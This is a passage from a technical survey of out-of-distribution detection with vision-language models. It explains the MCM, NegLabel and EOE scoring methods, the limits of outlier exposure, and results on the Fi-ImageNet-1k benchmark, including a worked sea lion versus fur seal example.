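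CLIP must also have learned what the added names refer to. When Fort and colleagues put "the opposite of" in front of each CIFAR-100 name, AUROC fell to 61.4%, lower than with no added names. Names therefore depend more on pre-training than pictures do. A short DNA sequence from a new bacterium, the equivalent of a picture, helped a network that had never trained on that class, but the phrase "fur seal" helps only if the network has learned from captions what fur seals look like.

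Ming, Cai and colleagues (2022), in *Delving into Out-of-Distribution Detection with Vision-Language Representations*, object that this method assumes someone already knows the OOD classes. Their alternative, maximum concept matching (MCM), uses only the ID names. If s_i is the cosine similarity between the image and the name of class i, the score is

S_MCM(x) = the largest value of exp(s_i/τ) / [exp(s_1/τ) + … + exp(s_K/τ)]

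The temperature τ controls how strongly the softmax magnifies differences between similarities. Apart from the source of the logits, this score is MSP. Ming and colleagues argue that the softmax helps separate ID from OOD images here, although it can worsen the separation with an ordinary classifier. CLIP's similarities to different class names tend to be close together, and the softmax magnifies the best match's lead, which is usually larger for ID images. They prove that with a high enough temperature, the softmax score has a false positive rate no higher than that of the largest raw similarity, provided that an OOD image's similarities to the ID names other than its best match are roughly equal. The proof only compares the two scores, so it does not guarantee that either will reject a fur seal that closely matches "sea lion".

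MCM did very well when the ID classes were narrow and the OOD images were plants, scenes and textures. Its average FPR@95 was 0.1% with car models as the ID set and 1.9% with food dishes, but 32.6% with 100 ImageNet classes. The car and food tests are easy in the same way as the earlier Food-101 tests. Bitterwolf and colleagues found that zero-shot CLIP with MCM could not compete on NINCO with classifiers trained on ImageNet-1k.

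### Adding thousands of other names

Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Label Guided OOD Detection with Pretrained Vision-Language Models*, return to the idea of adding names, but without knowing the OOD classes. Their method, NegLabel, takes about 10,000 "negative" names from WordNet and measures what share of the total similarity falls on the ID names:

S(x) = A / (A + B)

A is the sum of exp(s/τ) over the ID names, and B is the same sum over the negative names. Because A includes all the ID names instead of only the largest term, an image that matches two ID classes about equally still scores highly. NegLabel therefore avoids a weakness of MSP, which confuses uncertainty about the label with uncertainty about whether the image is OOD.

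An example with two ID names, "sea lion" and "otter", shows how much depends on the choice of negative names. Jiang and colleagues note that CLIP's similarities are typically around 0.3 for a matching image and text and around 0.1 for a mismatch. Suppose two photographs have these similarities:

| Photograph | "sea lion" | "otter" | "fur seal" | "teapot" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sea lion | 0.30 | 0.22 | 0.27 | 0.10 |
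| Fur seal | 0.28 | 0.20 | 0.31 | 0.10 |

With τ = 0.01, the scores are:

| Photograph | MCM | NegLabel with "teapot" | NegLabel with "fur seal" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sea lion | 0.9997 | 1.0000 | 0.953 |
| Fur seal | 0.9997 | 1.0000 | 0.047 |

MCM cannot separate the photographs because "sea lion" leads "otter" by 0.08 in both. Adding "fur seal" separates them easily. For the fur seal photograph, the new name contributes exp(31) to the denominator, about 20 times as much as the exp(28) from "sea lion". For the sea lion photograph, it contributes only exp(27), compared with exp(30) from "sea lion". Adding "teapot" has no visible effect. Even 10,000 names that matched the fur seal photograph as poorly as "teapot" does would lower its score by less than 0.0002.

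NegLabel nevertheless favors names like "teapot". It ranks WordNet's nouns and adjectives by how little they resemble the ID names and keeps the least similar as negative names, because a name close to an ID class may also match ID images and lower their scores. When comparing a word with the ID names, it largely ignores the 5% closest to that word, so that one unusual class does not rule out a useful word. To limit the damage from accidental matches, NegLabel also divides the negative names into groups, computes a score with each group and averages the results.

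Names far from the ImageNet classes work well when the OOD images are also far from those classes. On the usual OOD sets for ImageNet-1k, NegLabel averaged 94.2% AUROC and 25.4% FPR@95, while MCM averaged 91.5% AUROC. A plant that resembles no ImageNet class may well match one of the plant names among the 10,000. For an image closer to an ImageNet class, such as a fur seal, the ranking tends to discard the names that would help.

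*Envisioning Outlier Exposure by Large Language Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) introduced EOE, which asks a language model to suggest plausible outlier classes for the ID set. EOE adds these names to the denominator, along with a penalty term. *NegAS* (2026) applies negative names to object detectors, which locate objects in an image as well as naming them. It also gets candidate names from a language model, but keeps only those least similar to the ID names. It may therefore discard outlier classes that resemble ID classes, which a language model is well suited to suggest.

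All of these methods rely on guesses about the OOD classes rather than knowledge of them. NegLabel assumes that they will be unlike the ID classes, and EOE uses guesses generated by a language model. CLIP may be able to recognise a fur seal, but the score can use that ability only if "fur seal", or something close to it, is on the list of candidate labels.

### Training on the wrong outliers

Guessing is also a problem when the outliers are images. The original form of outlier exposure trains the whole network on a large set of OOD images and adds a loss term that pushes the classifier to assign equal probability to every ID class on those images. Adaloglou and colleagues warn that this helps only if the outliers are diverse and include no ID classes, which nobody can guarantee for a large external collection. An ID class among the outliers would teach the detector to reject valid inputs.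 This is the reverse of the leak described earlier, in which OOD images entered the ID data.

Li and colleagues tested the method with a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, using the outlier set TIN-597. The method improved detection on most test sets with new classes but not on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits that looks very different from photographs. It also reduced accuracy on ID classes, by more than 10% on pictures of those classes that came from other collections or had added noise and blur. A network trained to give low confidence on a wide range of images may also give low confidence on an ordinary ship in an unusual photograph.

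That drawback does not necessarily apply to few-shot outlier exposure as Fort and colleagues use it. They leave the network's features unchanged and train only a small classifier on top of them, so an engineer could keep the original classifier for naming ID classes and use the new one only for detection.

Poorly chosen examples are a more general problem. In another experiment, Li and colleagues trained a classifier on two ID classes from CIFAR-100, keyboards and porcupines, with a third output for OOD images. The OOD training images showed cups and skyscrapers. The classifier then recognised bottles and cans as OOD, since they resemble cups, but not hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines. Using so few classes exaggerates the problem, because the network may not learn a feature that separates hamsters from porcupines. Pre-trained features would probably separate them, but the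 third output would still need suitable examples to learn which features to use.

### Fi-ImageNet-1k

Fi-ImageNet-1k, a September 2026 benchmark built from labelling errors in ImageNet's validation set, makes the guessing problem measurable because every OOD image has a verified name. Rozumnyi and colleagues started with 2,597 validation images that an earlier relabelling project had not assigned to any ImageNet-1k class. Two annotators examined each image independently, using reverse image search, a description from the language model GPT-5.4 and pictures of the most similar ID classes. If they disagreed, a third annotator joined them, and they kept a verdict only if all three agreed.

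Only 655 of the images were OOD, while 962 showed an ID class and the annotators could not decide on the remaining 980. The OOD images cover 522 classes, and 358 of these images show a class closely related to their original label, such as another breed or a nearly identical instrument.

No detector handles these images well. The best supervised result was the FPR@95 of 64.4% reported earlier, from a linear probe of DINOv3-7B, a network with 6.7 billion parameters. Rozumnyi and colleagues then tested eight vision-language models, meaning CLIP and newer networks of the same kind, with different lists of negative names. SigLIP2-g, which has 1.9 billion parameters, did best with almost every list:

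| Negative names | Average FPR@95 over eight networks | FPR@95 for SigLIP2-g |
|---|---|---|
| None (best of seven scores) | 77.8% | 71.8% |
| 5,000 from WordNet, chosen by NegLabel | 74.6% | 68.9% |
| 500 suggested by a language model (EOE) | 70.2% | 64.6% |
| About 19,600 close relatives of the ID classes | 58.6% | 51.3% |
| Close relatives and WordNet names together | 58.8% | 51.2% |
| The true names of the 522 OOD classes | 13.8% | 6.0% |

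Rozumnyi and colleagues generated the close relatives by asking GPT-5.4 for 20 classes similar to each of the 1,000 ID classes. With these names, SigLIP2-g performed best on the benchmark, but it still accepted half of the OOD images as ID. It beat the best supervised detector by 13 points, far more than chance variation in 655 images would explain. Adding WordNet names improved the result by 0.1 points, which is not a meaningful difference.

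The kind of name mattered much more than the number. Close relatives lowered the average FPR@95 by 19.2 points, whereas distant WordNet names lowered it by only 3.2 points and made two of the eight networks worse. Asking for more relatives stopped helping at around 20 to 40 per class. When Rozumnyi and colleagues used every name from ten rounds of questions, an average of 74 per class, the FPR@95 rose slightly to 60.9%.

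GPT-5.4 may have had a small advantage here, since the annotators used its descriptions as part of the evidence for choosing the true names. If they tended to adopt its wording, its lists would match the test slightly too well. This would also apply to EOE, because Rozumnyi and colleagues used the same language model for both methods.

Like Li and colleagues' oracle, the last row of the table estimates how well the network could do with the right information, and is not a practical detector. Given the names of the OOD classes, SigLIP2-g can distinguish nearly all of the OOD images from the ID classes. The original CLIP-B/16 still accepts 33.6% of them as ID, so the smaller, older network seems to lack some of the necessary knowledge. The same measurement is also a rough test of familiarity for networks trained on web data, for which nobody has a list of pre-training classes.

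Rozumnyi and colleagues attribute the 45-point gap between 58.6% and 13.8% to missing names. Missing names probably explain most of the gap, but the two lists also differ greatly in length. ID images have far fewer chances to match a name by accident in a list of 522 than in one of 19,600, and the slight harm from using every suggested name shows that extra names can hurt detection. Adding the 522 true names to the 19,600 suggested ones would show how much of the gap comes from coverage alone.

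Which added names work best depends on the test. On the iNaturalist plants, close relatives gave an average FPR@95 of 40.4%, against 1.2% for WordNet names. EOE's results also depend on the kind of outlier requested in the prompt. The 70.2% in the table comes from a prompt for fine-grained outliers, the best of three prompts on that benchmark. A prompt for near-OOD classes gave 83.4%, worse than the 79.7% from MCM, which adds no names. On Places, the fine-grained prompt did worse than MCM, at 66.9% against 58.7%.

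Combining WordNet names with close relatives is a reasonable hedge. Across 13 other OOD sets, the combined list had the lowest average FPR@95 of the three lists, at 46.8%, but WordNet names alone were close at 47.2%. Neither list makes zero-shot detection the best choice in general. On NINCO, the eight vision-language models averaged an FPR@95 of 40.7% with the combined list, while eight supervised networks, each with its best score, averaged 27.9%. With the true names of the NINCO classes, the vision-language models averaged 5.3%.
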